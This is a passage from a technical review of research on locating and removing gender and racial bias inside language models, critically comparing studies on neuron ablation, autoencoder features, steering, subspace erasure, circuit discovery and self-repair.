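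For example, one neuron in OLMo's last layer raises the scores of words like "spokesman" and "handsome" and lowers those of "she", "her" and "woman". It ranks among the most important neurons for choosing a pronoun after a name, a noun like "sister" or a stereotyped word. A neuron this close to the output adjusts the pronoun whatever the source of the gender information. Ranking neurons by their influence on the answer therefore tends to find such neurons, even if stereotypes are separate from factual gender earlier in the network.

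The type of ablation also matters. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons in Llama to their average instead of zero, the expected answer's share fell from 67.7% to 61.5% on stereotyped prompts and only from 91.5% to 88.2% on factual ones. The model still ranked the right answer higher on 99% of the factual prompts. The ratio on stereotyped prompts fell to about 2.0, as it did with zeroing, so this looks much more like selective removal. In OLMo, though, averaging was far worse for factual gender. The expected answer's share fell from 90% to 58% on factual prompts, while it fell from 64% to 50% on stereotyped ones.

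### Selecting features by attribution or correlation

Shan and Mueller removed sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where x is the representation, each f is how active the feature with direction v is, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Ablating feature 1 means setting f₁ to zero, which subtracts f₁v₁.

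Ablating an autoencoder feature could be more selective than projection removal, because it changes nothing in texts where the feature is inactive. If a model had one feature for "female by definition" and another for "a job that women usually do", a researcher could delete the second without affecting "sister". However, ablating features can't remove any gender information contained in the reconstruction error ε, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained.

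Shan and Mueller compared two ways of choosing features. Attribution measures how much a feature raises the probability of the model's answer y:

effect = log p(y) − log p(y with f set to 0)

Attribution, meaning how much a feature contributes to the label the model writes, was estimated with integrated gradients because testing every feature separately would take too long. Correlation measures whether a feature tends to be active when the label is, for example, "female" and inactive when it is "male". The two measures can disagree. A feature might be active on every woman's name and so correlate highly with gender, yet have no attribution because the model doesn't use it to choose a label. Another might have high attribution because it helps the model write any label at all, even though it has no correlation with gender.

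The model was Gemma-2-9B, which received lists of eight words with the instruction to write "Male" or "Female" after each. For first names, most items have a right answer, so the score is accuracy. For professions there is none, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels and an even split. If p is the share of "Female" labels for a profession, then

bias = p log₂(2p) + (1 − p) log₂(2(1 − p))

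This score is 0 if half the labels are "Female" and 1 if the model always gives the same label. In a third task, the model had to say which level of education each profession requires. Its answers were compared with official US labour statistics, and a higher score means that they are further from those figures.

For each task and each selection method, they set the top 100 features in every layer to zero at the last token of each word.

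| Features removed | Name accuracy | Gender bias for professions | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 0.686 | 1.692 |
| Gender of names, attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | not tested |
| Gender of names, correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | not tested |
| Gender of professions, attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 | 2.266 |
| Gender of professions, correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 | 1.650 |
| Education, attribution | not tested | 0.619 | 2.969 |
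| Education, correlation | not tested | 0.656 | 1.172 |

Shan and Mueller's main result for gender, in the second row, is that profession bias fell by 6.1% and name accuracy rose by 0.8% of its original value. They take this as evidence that stereotypes and gender recognition rely on independent mechanisms.

### How much a 6.1% reduction means

Nearly all professions had exactly the same score before and after this edit. Shan and Mueller name three that improved, with drops of 0.59 for cooks, 0.54 for CEOs and 0.54 for supervisors. Together, these drops lower the average over all 41 professions by 0.041, which is nearly all of its fall from 0.686 to 0.644.

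Each profession appeared eight times. A profession with eight identical labels has a bias of 1, and one with seven of one label and one of the other has a bias of 0.456, so changing a single label lowers the bias by 0.54. The drop of 0.59 for cooks is consistent with one changed label out of seven, the number that would remain if one answer were invalid. The 6.1% reduction may therefore reflect only three changed labels out of 328. An edit that small would be unlikely to damage name recognition, whether or not the two mechanisms were independent.

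In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the same kind of edit reduced profession bias by 24% without lowering name accuracy. But the bias started at 0.115, so the absolute reduction was only about 0.03.

The appendix reports much greater damage to the model, a 70.5% rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. This rise came from removing the attribution features for the gender of professions, which lowered bias by 3.5%. The appendix pairs the rise with the 6.1% reduction in bias, but that reduction came from removing the features for the gender of names. For those features, Shan and Mueller give only the average rise in perplexity over four selection methods, which is 24%.

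The 70.5% rise is also less serious than it sounds. GPT-2 Large scored the short lists that Gemma wrote, so the measure mainly detects odd punctuation and spacing. About 98% of the labels in the gender and profession tests were still valid. The rise is evidence that the edit made Gemma worse at formatting lists, but it is a poor measure of Gemma's general command of English.

The effects on education are a better reason to doubt that the edits are selective. Removing the attribution features for education raised education bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Counsellors went from 75% "Master" and 25% "Bachelor" to 86% "Bachelor" and 14% "High school". Removing the attribution features for the gender of professions reduced gender bias by 3.5%, but it also raised education bias by 34%, as the model lost some of its knowledge of which jobs require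 which degrees.

Removing the education features reduced gender bias by 9.7%, more than removing any of the feature sets chosen for gender did. If the gender features were a dedicated mechanism for stereotypes, removing them should have reduced the bias more.

Shan and Mueller examined some of the top attribution features for the gender and race of names and found that they respond to dates and numbers, program code and scientific terms. They suggest that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence, which it then links to gender and race. A simpler possibility is that many of these features help the model write a neatly formatted list. That would fit the rise in perplexity. Attribution would select such features because they affect the probability of any label.

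Their strongest evidence comes from Winogender, where a model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to. On 240 sentences in which the pronoun goes against the occupation's majority gender, removing the attribution features for the gender of professions raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Their figures imply that accuracy on the sentences that fit the stereotype fell from about 87% to 85%, so the gap between the two sets of sentences shrank from about 17 points to 5.

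It is less clear which features were responsible for the improvement. All four selection methods raised accuracy on the difficult sentences to between 78% and 80%, including correlation, which hadn't reduced profession bias at all in the main test. Random features might have done the same, but Shan and Mueller report no comparison with them.

### Removing gender cues from a profession classifier

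Feature removal works much better when the task doesn't require any knowledge of gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in the *Bias in Bios* biographies, using representations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They deliberately trained it on only male professors and female nurses, so it could get a perfect score using gender alone, and it relied mostly on gender.

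Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that most affect the classifier's decision and shows them to a person, who decides which are irrelevant to the task. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of what the person would remove. Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows its accuracy on the group, out of the four, that it classified least accurately.

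| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data included no correctly labelled male nurses. Removing neurons instead left the classifier far more dependent on gender, although that test was meant to show the best that neuron removal could achieve. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later raised profession accuracy by another 1.7% with autoencoders trained to capture rare concepts.

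A critique on the forum LessWrong, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the test is too simple. Biographies are full of words like "she" and "his", so an autoencoder could pass the test with features that only detect particular words.

The test also doesn't require SHIFT to separate stereotypes from factual gender. The classifier used the pronouns in the text, which are factual gender, but its task didn't require them, so SHIFT could delete all of that information. Affine concept editing had the same advantage in hiring decisions. A model that has to continue "The sister said that" needs factual gender, and removing its detectors of feminine pronouns would delete information it needs.

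### Turning a feature up or down

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested features in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, out of millions, and added a multiple of each to the model's representations. Accuracy on general knowledge questions stayed close to normal for multiples between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, sometimes until the model was unusable.

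One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Turning it up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score on the BBQ questions by 10%, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%. The feature wasn't generally active in texts about age, so nobody could have predicted this from where it was active. A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, but changing the feature can have quite different effects. This is a problem for methods like SHIFT, which require someone to pick out stereotype features by reading examples.

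Two features with a more general meaning worked better. Turning up one for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ. Turning up one for "neutrality and impartiality" reduced bias across all nine categories, though possibly with a slight loss of accuracy. Both features make the model more even-handed in general and aren't specific to gender bias, so these results don't support the idea that the stereotype has a removable part of its own. Anthropic also warns that its scores are noisy, with ten sampled answers per question, and that in limited tests prompts worked about as precisely as features.

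### Erasing the stereotype and protecting the rest

Another approach is to look for both stereotypical and factual gender and protect the factual kind. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) prove that LEACE can erase the stereotype without changing the link to factual gender if a representation carries the two in perpendicular subspaces and they are independent given the representation. They add that real models are unlikely to satisfy these conditions.

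A small example shows what happens if the directions are not perpendicular. Suppose factual gender lies along (1, 0) and the stereotype along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out the stereotype turns (1, 0) into

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The factual gender signal has shrunk from length 1 to 0.8, and a later layer that reads it along the original direction receives only 0.64.

Their method, 2DAMA, therefore leaves some of the stereotype signal in place to preserve factual gender. It collects representations from prompts like "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 professions, and from the same prompts with the profession replaced by words from 13 pairs like "king" and "queen". It then splits the output of a feed-forward layer into perpendicular dimensions and measures how strongly each is related to stereotype and to factual gender. It keeps a dimension if its link to the stereotype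 is less than 5% as strong as its link to factual gender. It erases the other dimensions that carry the stereotype by permanently changing the layer's weights.

To measure the result, Limisiewicz and colleagues used professions that the edit had not seen. They took y, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she", and fitted

y = a_s × (stereotype rating) + a_f × (factual rating) + constant

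People gave the ratings, which run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A model with no stereotypes would have a_s = 0, and erasing stereotypes selectively would leave a_f unchanged. "Plain" is the same edit without protection.

| Model | a_s before | a_s plain | a_s 2DAMA | a_f before | a_f plain | a_f 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
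| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

Protection partly worked in Llama 2 13B, where it preserved 0.047 of the factual coefficient and restored only 0.021 of the stereotype. In Llama 3 8B it preserved 0.052 and restored 0.056, so it had about the same effect as a weaker edit would have. Even with protection, all three models lost between 36% and 40% of their factual coefficient, while the stereotype fell by about half. Scores on general tests of language and reasoning changed little, so those tests alone would not have revealed the loss.

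The pattern inside the layers is a more serious problem for the idea that the stereotype sits in a small removable part. In each of the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased between 304 and 782 dimensions and kept between 12 and 22. The stereotype was spread weakly over many dimensions, while factual gender was concentrated in a few with a strong signal. A method that deletes the strongest gender direction is therefore likely to remove factual gender first.

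The edit also removed about 99% of the stereotype's linear signal from those layers and 54% to 69% of the signal for factual gender, but a_s fell only by half. The rest of the stereotype must reach the output some other way, perhaps through layers that the edit didn't touch or through nonlinear combinations.

Editing a translation model to reduce stereotyping can make it worse at translating factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R and tested it on sentences that state a person's gender. In Czech, the unedited model chose the right grammatical gender slightly more reliably for men than for women, with a gap of 2.1 points. After the plain edit, the model relied less on stereotypes but was much worse at translating women as women, and the gap grew to 17.7 points. Protecting factual gender at the usual 5% threshold reduced the gap to 14.6 points. Raising the threshold to 100%,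 so that the method kept every dimension more closely linked to factual gender than to the stereotype, reduced it to 7.2 points but undid much of the improvement on stereotypes. In German, raising the threshold to 100% reversed the gap, leaving the model 10.1 points better for women than for men.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies removed different components, and Marks and colleagues' comparison shows that features can separate gender from profession far better than neurons can. Veloso and Schütze might have found less damage if they had removed features. However, 2DAMA doesn't rely on neurons either, and the model still lost more than a third of its factual gender.

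The name test and GKnow also tested different knowledge. An edit could harm a model's ability to label "Mary" as female without harming its ability to continue "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she", or the reverse. The name test also counts only which label the model chose, so a model whose confidence in "Female" fell from 95% to 60% would get the same score as before, while GKnow would record the loss.

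The size of the effect probably explains more than either of these. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed only 10 neurons in Llama, the expected answer's share on stereotyped prompts fell from 67.7% to 63.6%, a relative fall of 6%. On factual prompts it fell from 91.5% to 90.1%, and the model still preferred the right answer 98.9% of the time. This edit would also have looked nearly harmless if measured by accuracy, as in Shan and Mueller's name test. Zeroing 50 neurons seriously damaged factual gender in Veloso and Schütze's test, but it also had five times as large an effect on stereotyped prompts. Shan and Mueller's 6.1% is a change in a different score, so the comparison is rough, but the effect in their main test never got as large as the one that made entanglement obvious in GKnow.

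Shan and Mueller's Winogender result doesn't fit this explanation, because bias fell a lot and the side effects were small. It is the best evidence in either study that selective removal is possible. But Winogender concerns occupations, and they didn't check whether the same edited model would still follow "sister" with "she".

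## Whether the located parts stay the same when wording, task or training changes

A developer who deletes a gender direction or switches off a few heads needs the edit to keep working on untested prompts and after further training. This requirement, premise 5, can fail even when the edit is complete and selective on the prompts used to find the part. Most studies search for the part once, on one kind of text, but Chandna and colleagues repeated their search with different sentences and after further training.

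### How edge attribution patching scores a connection

One study searched for connections between components rather than for individual heads or neurons. Because all components share the residual stream, each one has a connection, or edge, to every later one. The study counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, 810,703 in GPT-2 Large and 1,592,881 in Llama 2.

Patching can measure an edge's effect exactly, but it takes a separate run for each edge, or about 1.6 million runs per pair of prompts in Llama 2. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut, edge attribution patching. It runs the model once on the normal prompt and once on a changed version, then makes one backward pass to find how sensitive the measured behaviour L is to each edge:

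score = (e_changed − e_normal) · ∂L/∂e

Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) for the normal prompt and (0.5, 1) for the changed one, and the sensitivities are 0.2 and 0.4. The score is −1.5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4 = −0.3, so patching this edge should lower L by about 0.3. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

The formula assumes that the network responds linearly, which it doesn't. When Syed and colleagues compared the scores with real patching in a small model that completes documentation for Python code, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the scores were about twice as large as the true effects. The method still recovered known circuits better than a much slower search on two of three tasks. But in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits made from the method's top 5% of edges scored below 0.3 on faithfulness,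 even on the data used to find them. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour. Circuits from a version of the method that averages the sensitivity over several steps never scored that low. So a change in the selected edges could come from the method as well as from the model.

### What "highly localized" amounts to

Chandna and colleagues measured gender bias by comparing the probabilities of male and female words as continuations of a prompt. They used two sentence forms, with 320 prompts for each. They also measured nationality bias, defined as a model's tendency to continue a sentence about a nationality positively or negatively.

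They conclude that both biases are highly localized, partly because the important edges cluster in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small (5 of 12 layers), layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 Large (5 of 36), and layers 0 to 11, 30 and 31 of Llama 2 (14 of 32). "A small subset" fairly describes the layers in GPT-2 Large, but in the other two models they make up more than 40% of the total.

The other evidence comes from ablating edges, starting with the most important, and measuring how far the bias score falls. Lowering the score by 90% required ablating up to 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large.

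Whether that counts as localized depends on what the percentages are of, which the wording leaves unclear. If they are percentages of all edges in the model, the drop took about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, 486,000 in GPT-2 Large and 637,000 in Llama 2, which would not be a small part of any of them. They could instead be percentages of a shortlist, such as the top 400 edges that the researchers used for GPT-2 Small in another experiment. In that case, 160 edges would be enough in GPT-2 Small, a surprisingly small number.

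The first reading is more likely. The plot's caption refers to the percentage of edges ablated from each model, and corrupting all 400 shortlisted edges in GPT-2 Small lowered gender bias in the output by only about 20%. It would be odd if corrupting 160 of them (40%) lowered it by 90%, although the two experiments may measure bias differently. If the first reading is right, the 90% drop is weak evidence about bias, because a model that has lost 40% of its connections may no longer predict "he" or "she" with any confidence. The results include no comparison with ablating the same number of random edges.

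Chandna and colleagues' shortlist experiment is better evidence. They corrupted the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2, then measured the change in gender bias and in the models' ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and to pick out names in a text.

| Model and sentence form | Share of all edges | Gender bias | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
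| GPT-2 Small, first | 1.2% | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, second | 1.2% | −19.9% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| GPT-2 Large, first | 0.12% | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| GPT-2 Large, second | 0.12% | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama 2, first | 0.19% | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |
| Llama 2, second | 0.19% | −25.0% | −7.1% | −3.9% |

In Llama 2, fewer than one edge in 500 carried at least a quarter of the measured bias, so the bias is not spread evenly over the network. The edit was also fairly selective in GPT-2 Small, but in GPT-2 Large it reduced grammar performance more than it reduced bias. Results for nationality were more extreme. In GPT-2 Small, the edit cut bias by 36% for one sentence form but also lowered performance by 23% on grammar and 20% on names. In GPT-2 Large, bias rose by 9% for one form and fell by 71% for the other.

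The side effects may occur because almost any prediction probably depends on the highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. In GPT-2 Large, the top edge for gender bias runs from the last feed-forward block to the output, and the same edge ranks first for nationality bias. In Llama 2, the top three gender edges all connect the last two feed-forward blocks to each other or to the output. In GPT-2 Small, however, the top gender edge runs from the starting vectors into the first feed-forward block, which fits the strong early effects that Vig and colleagues found for professions.

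### New sentences and new training

For gender, the top edges overlapped substantially between the two sentence forms. In Llama 2, the three highest-scoring edges were the same and in the same order. For nationality, the two forms shared hardly any important edges. Chandna and colleagues infer that models represent gender more consistently than nationality.

That may be true, but the sentence forms could explain part of the difference. In Llama 2, prompts in the two gender forms have nearly identical average lengths, about 13 tokens, while those in the two nationality forms average 7 and 10. If the gender forms are more alike, more overlap would be expected. The comparison also uses only two forms for each type of bias.

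Studies of other tasks suggest that more varied prompts would reveal more change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small matches a verb to its subject ("the book on the table is", "the books on the table are"). The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, even though the grammatical rule is the same. The researchers also found template-dependent circuits in two other tasks, and training a model to use fewer connections didn't solve the problem. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

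If this holds for gender bias, a circuit found with "The nurse said that" might play little part in how the model completes a reference letter for a nurse. But the tasks in the study have strict rules, and associations between words might behave differently.

Chandna and colleagues' fine-tuning result also concerns nationality. They trained the models further on one of two datasets, one pairing every country with positive words and the other consisting of Shakespeare. The edges important for nationality bias changed noticeably with both datasets in all three models, even though Shakespeare is unrelated to the test sentences. They show this comparison for only one of the nationality forms. Gender edges were more stable across wordings, so they might also be more stable across training.

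The edges also vary quite a lot when neither the wording nor the model changes, and any such change has to be interpreted against that variation. Wu and colleagues found that the circuit shifts when a researcher draws a new sample of prompts from the same source, and they developed a scoring method that reduces this problem without removing it. With an older search method, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) obtained substantially different circuits by changing the order in which the search visited the attention heads within each layer. Circuits were still more stable than chance in one model on one task, where *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured an instability of 0.27 across different versions of the same analysis, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

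Overlap between edges may also understate stability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that it gives every edge equal weight, so a few strong edges could stay in place while hundreds of weak ones change. Something like this happened with nationality in GPT-2 Small, where the top two edges were the same for both forms despite the low overall overlap. Veloso and Schütze found a circuit for stereotyped words that could also perform the pronoun circuit's task, although the two circuits shared few edges. A better test of stability would be to delete the edges found with one wording and measure bias with another.

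### A race subspace that worked for one prompt format

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, ran a test of that kind for race instead of gender. Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B made university admission and hiring decisions in which only the applicant's name indicated race. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones.

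They looked for a race subspace using distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from its effect on the model's decisions. Take two applicants with representations h₁ and h₂. The edit keeps everything in h₁ outside the subspace and replaces the part inside it with the corresponding part of h₂:

h₁′ = P⊥h₁ + Ph₂

Here P projects onto the subspace and P⊥ onto everything perpendicular to it. Training adjusts the subspace until the edited model makes the decision it would have made if the first applicant had the second applicant's name. In Gemma, at the last token of the prompt in layer 10, this worked for up to 85% of test pairs. The subspace has 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions, or about a quarter.

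Nguyen and Tan then tried two ways to remove bias. Averaging replaces each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races, while projection deletes the component. They measured bias on a scale from 0 to 50, as the spread in decisions when only the applicant's race changes.

For admissions, averaging lowered Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 (58%), and projection lowered it to 2.60 (81%). Acceptance rates rose by 5 and 8 percentage points, respectively. For hiring, with a subspace trained on hiring, averaging lowered the score from 8.55 to 5.31 (38%). Projection lowered it to zero, but only because the model rejected everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect in both tasks. As with Gemma-3 in Karvonen and Marks's early tests, removing a component did much more damage than setting it to a typical value.

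Nguyen and Tan tested whether a subspace trained on admissions prompts written as ordinary sentences transfers to three new settings. These are Gemma's bias scores, with the percentage-point change in acceptance rate in brackets.

| New setting | Unedited | Race subspace averaged | 500 random dimensions deleted | Whole representation averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
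| Admissions, bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |

The subspace transferred to hiring, a different decision described in similar sentences. It failed when the same admissions information appeared as a bulleted list. The bias score fell only because the model now accepted 1% to 5% of applicants of each race. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace greatly reduced the bias, but averaging the whole representation did about as well, so the reduction may have little to do with the subspace. In Llama, neither edit meaningfully reduced bias in any new setting.

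Even the transfer to hiring is less impressive than it looks, because deleting random dimensions removed almost half of the bias there, with a similar change in the acceptance rate. That control is unstable, though, since Gemma rejected everyone when Nguyen and Tan deleted random dimensions one layer earlier or later.

Karvonen and Marks's directions, in contrast, transferred from synthetic scenarios to real résumés. Both results can be right, because the methods differ in ways that should affect transfer. Karvonen and Marks computed one direction per layer from simple averages and edited every token. Nguyen and Tan trained 500 dimensions to reproduce decisions on one kind of prompt, then edited only the last token in one layer. By that point the model has combined race with the applicant's grades and any effects of the format, and 500 trained dimensions can easily fit those details. The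 failure with the bulleted list is therefore good evidence that this subspace was specific to its prompts, but weaker evidence that the model represents race differently in a list. Model size could matter too, since Karvonen and Marks's models were at least four times as large.

Race may also be a harder case than gender. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for editing models' internals, cites a study that found racial information more scattered across early and middle feed-forward layers than gender information.

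### Names, pronouns and writing style

A hiring prompt can indicate an applicant's gender through a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement. If a model processes these cues in different parts, a researcher who tests only one cue may miss the parts that process the others.

A master's student posted a small exploratory experiment on an online forum. GPT-2 Small continued 20 sentences like "Alice gave Bob the book because", where only the names indicate gender, and 20 like "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because", where the text states it. Patching identified five heads for each kind of prompt, with two in common. Zeroing the five heads found with gendered names reversed the model's slight preference for the expected pronoun on those prompts. The score gap fell from 0.107 to −0.038, and the odds from about 1.11 to 0.96. The post reports that the same ablation had no harmful effect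 on the prompts with stated gender.

That would mean that GPT-2 uses different heads for the two cues, but the result for stated gender is uncertain. The post gives the original gap for stated gender as 0.574, while its ablation figures imply 0.292. The gap after ablation was 0.359, which is slightly above 0.292 but more than a third below 0.574. The experiment also did not ablate random heads for comparison, and it tested gender that names suggest or the text states, not stereotypes about professions. The result is weak evidence that the heads differ, though it justifies a larger test.

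Writing style can also be a cue. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", while the other avoided them. Neither stated the user's gender. Across four models, the first version tended to get plainer answers, most consistently for emails and job applications. The answers were also less formal.

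When an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name was added, the name had virtually no effect on the answers, but style still affected them. Removing the influence of names would therefore not have helped.

It is less clear whether the model processes style and names separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe distinguished the two styles with 98.8% accuracy, and another identified the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both probes did best at layer 5. Van Koevering and Field say in one place that the two signals share the same representational space and in another that they occupy largely orthogonal subspaces. The probe results don't show which description is right, because two signals can peak in the same layer whether they lie along the same direction or perpendicular ones. Finding out would require comparing the directions, or deleting one and testing the other. The style probe worked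 equally well with men's and women's names, which is compatible with separate directions but doesn't prove them.

The model may give simpler answers to hesitant requests whoever seems to have written them, without treating style as a sign of gender. This would still disadvantage women if they write hesitantly more often, but there would be no gender representation to delete. Van Koevering and Field found that adding the style direction at layer 5 made the model's own writing more hesitant. But the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths, so the direction seems to be entangled with features the model needs in order to write.

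A concept can act as a gender cue even when the person in the text doesn't engage with it. *Guilt by Association* (2026) had nine models guess a person's gender after a sentence that mentioned a concept with a gender association. When the person didn't engage with a concept associated with women, the models guessed "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral concept. Averaged over all concepts, the shift was 73% as large as when the person did engage with the concept. The study measured only behaviour, so the shift could depend on the usual gender direction. But an edit at the tokens that refer to the person might come too late or in the wrong place, because the association comes from a different word.

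### The same bias under different prompts

The bias itself can be very stable. *Bias after Prompting* used WinoBias sentences to measure how much more often a model links each of 40 occupations to "he" than to "she". In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the scores from continuing a text had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations with those from answering a multiple-choice question, with or without examples. The correlations between two base models and their versions trained to follow instructions were 0.98 and 0.99.

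A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the bias can differ in strength. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the model received a multiple-choice question. A prompt can also change which way occupations lean. When the prompt for Llama 3 8B began with statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men, the correlation became −0.62.

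The researchers also examined Mistral 7B's attention heads for a possible reason for this stability. For each of the 1,024 heads, they recorded how often it attended most strongly to a pairing of occupation and pronoun. This hardly changed between the two kinds of prompt, except in three heads, where the difference was still small. The result is consistent with the same heads carrying the bias in both cases, but it doesn't show that the heads have the same effect on the answer. Both prompts contained the same WinoBias sentence, so similar attention within that sentence is unsurprising.

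Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with their average lowered Mistral's bias from 34% to 27%. Replacing just one head lowered it to 31.5% and raised accuracy on unambiguous sentences that go against the stereotype from 74% to 79%. This is encouraging for localisation because changing one head in a thousand measurably reduced bias and made the model more accurate on these sentences. However, the experiment only tested the model on continuing a text. Testing premise 5 would have required disabling the same heads and then asking the multiple-choice questions.

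The bias remains stable through instruction training, but if Chandna and colleagues' results for nationality extend to gender, the edges that matter most for it could still change during fine-tuning. A developer would then have to repeat the search for those edges after every round of training. Neither study tested whether an edit found before fine-tuning still reduces bias afterwards.

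## Why depth makes local removal a strong assumption

After someone deletes a gender direction from a table of word vectors, nothing recomputes the vectors. After someone deletes a direction or a head inside a language model, all the later layers still have to run, and they compute their outputs from the edited vectors. If g is the part that an edit subtracts from a token's vector, then

change in the last vector = −g + the changes in what all later layers add

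Deleting one part removes a bias only if those later changes are small, or at least don't put the bias back, and nothing in a transformer's design ensures this.

### How a deleted bias can come back

Suppose an edit deletes the gender component from the vector at "that" in "The nurse said that", after the fifth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. The vector at "nurse" still has its own gender component, and heads in the remaining seven layers can copy it to "that" again. Some of those heads may have been supplying the same information before the edit, in which case either source is enough to produce the bias and the edit has removed only one.

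Editing every token at that layer would stop heads from copying the deleted component, but feed-forward blocks could still rebuild it from other features that correlate with gender. In the toy example with three coordinates, deleting the first coordinate turned "nurse" into (0, 0.7, 0.4) and "engineer" into (0, −0.7, 0.4). A later neuron could activate when the second coordinate is positive and subtract its value from the first. This would turn "nurse" into (−0.7, 0.7, 0.4), slightly further to the female side than before the edit, while the first coordinate of "engineer" would stay at zero. Such a neuron is plausible because gender stereotypes about professions involve inferring gender from a profession. Other neurons could rebuild gender from nonlinear combinations of features, as in the example of four points with equal averages.

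Normalisation also changes what remains. Before computing word scores, the model divides the last vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. Deleting a head's output often makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in a word's score:

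change = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

If the old score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, deleting the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rescaling matters less for gender bias, because it multiplies the scores of "she" and "he" by the same factor. If deleting a head reduces the gap between them from 2.0 to 1.6, rescaling by 1.02 raises it only to 1.63.

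### Two heads and a wrong subtraction

Suppose one head adds 1.2 to the score of the stereotyped answer, relative to the alternative, and a later head adds 0.3. The total is 1.5, which means odds of about 4.5 to 1. When a developer switches off the early head, the later head adds 1.0 instead of 0.3, so the total falls only to 1.0 and the odds to about 2.7 to 1. The developer expected the later head to stay at 0.3, which would have left odds of about 1.3 to 1.

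The later head might attend to "nurse" only weakly when the vector at the last token already favours a pronoun, and more strongly when it doesn't, without being a dedicated backup.

A researcher who switched off one head at a time would also misjudge where the bias is, attributing 0.5 to the early head and 0.3 to the later one and leaving 0.7 of the 1.5 unexplained. The researcher might conclude that almost half of the bias is spread over the rest of the network, and would have to switch off both heads together to find that they carry all of it.

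### Self-repair in real models

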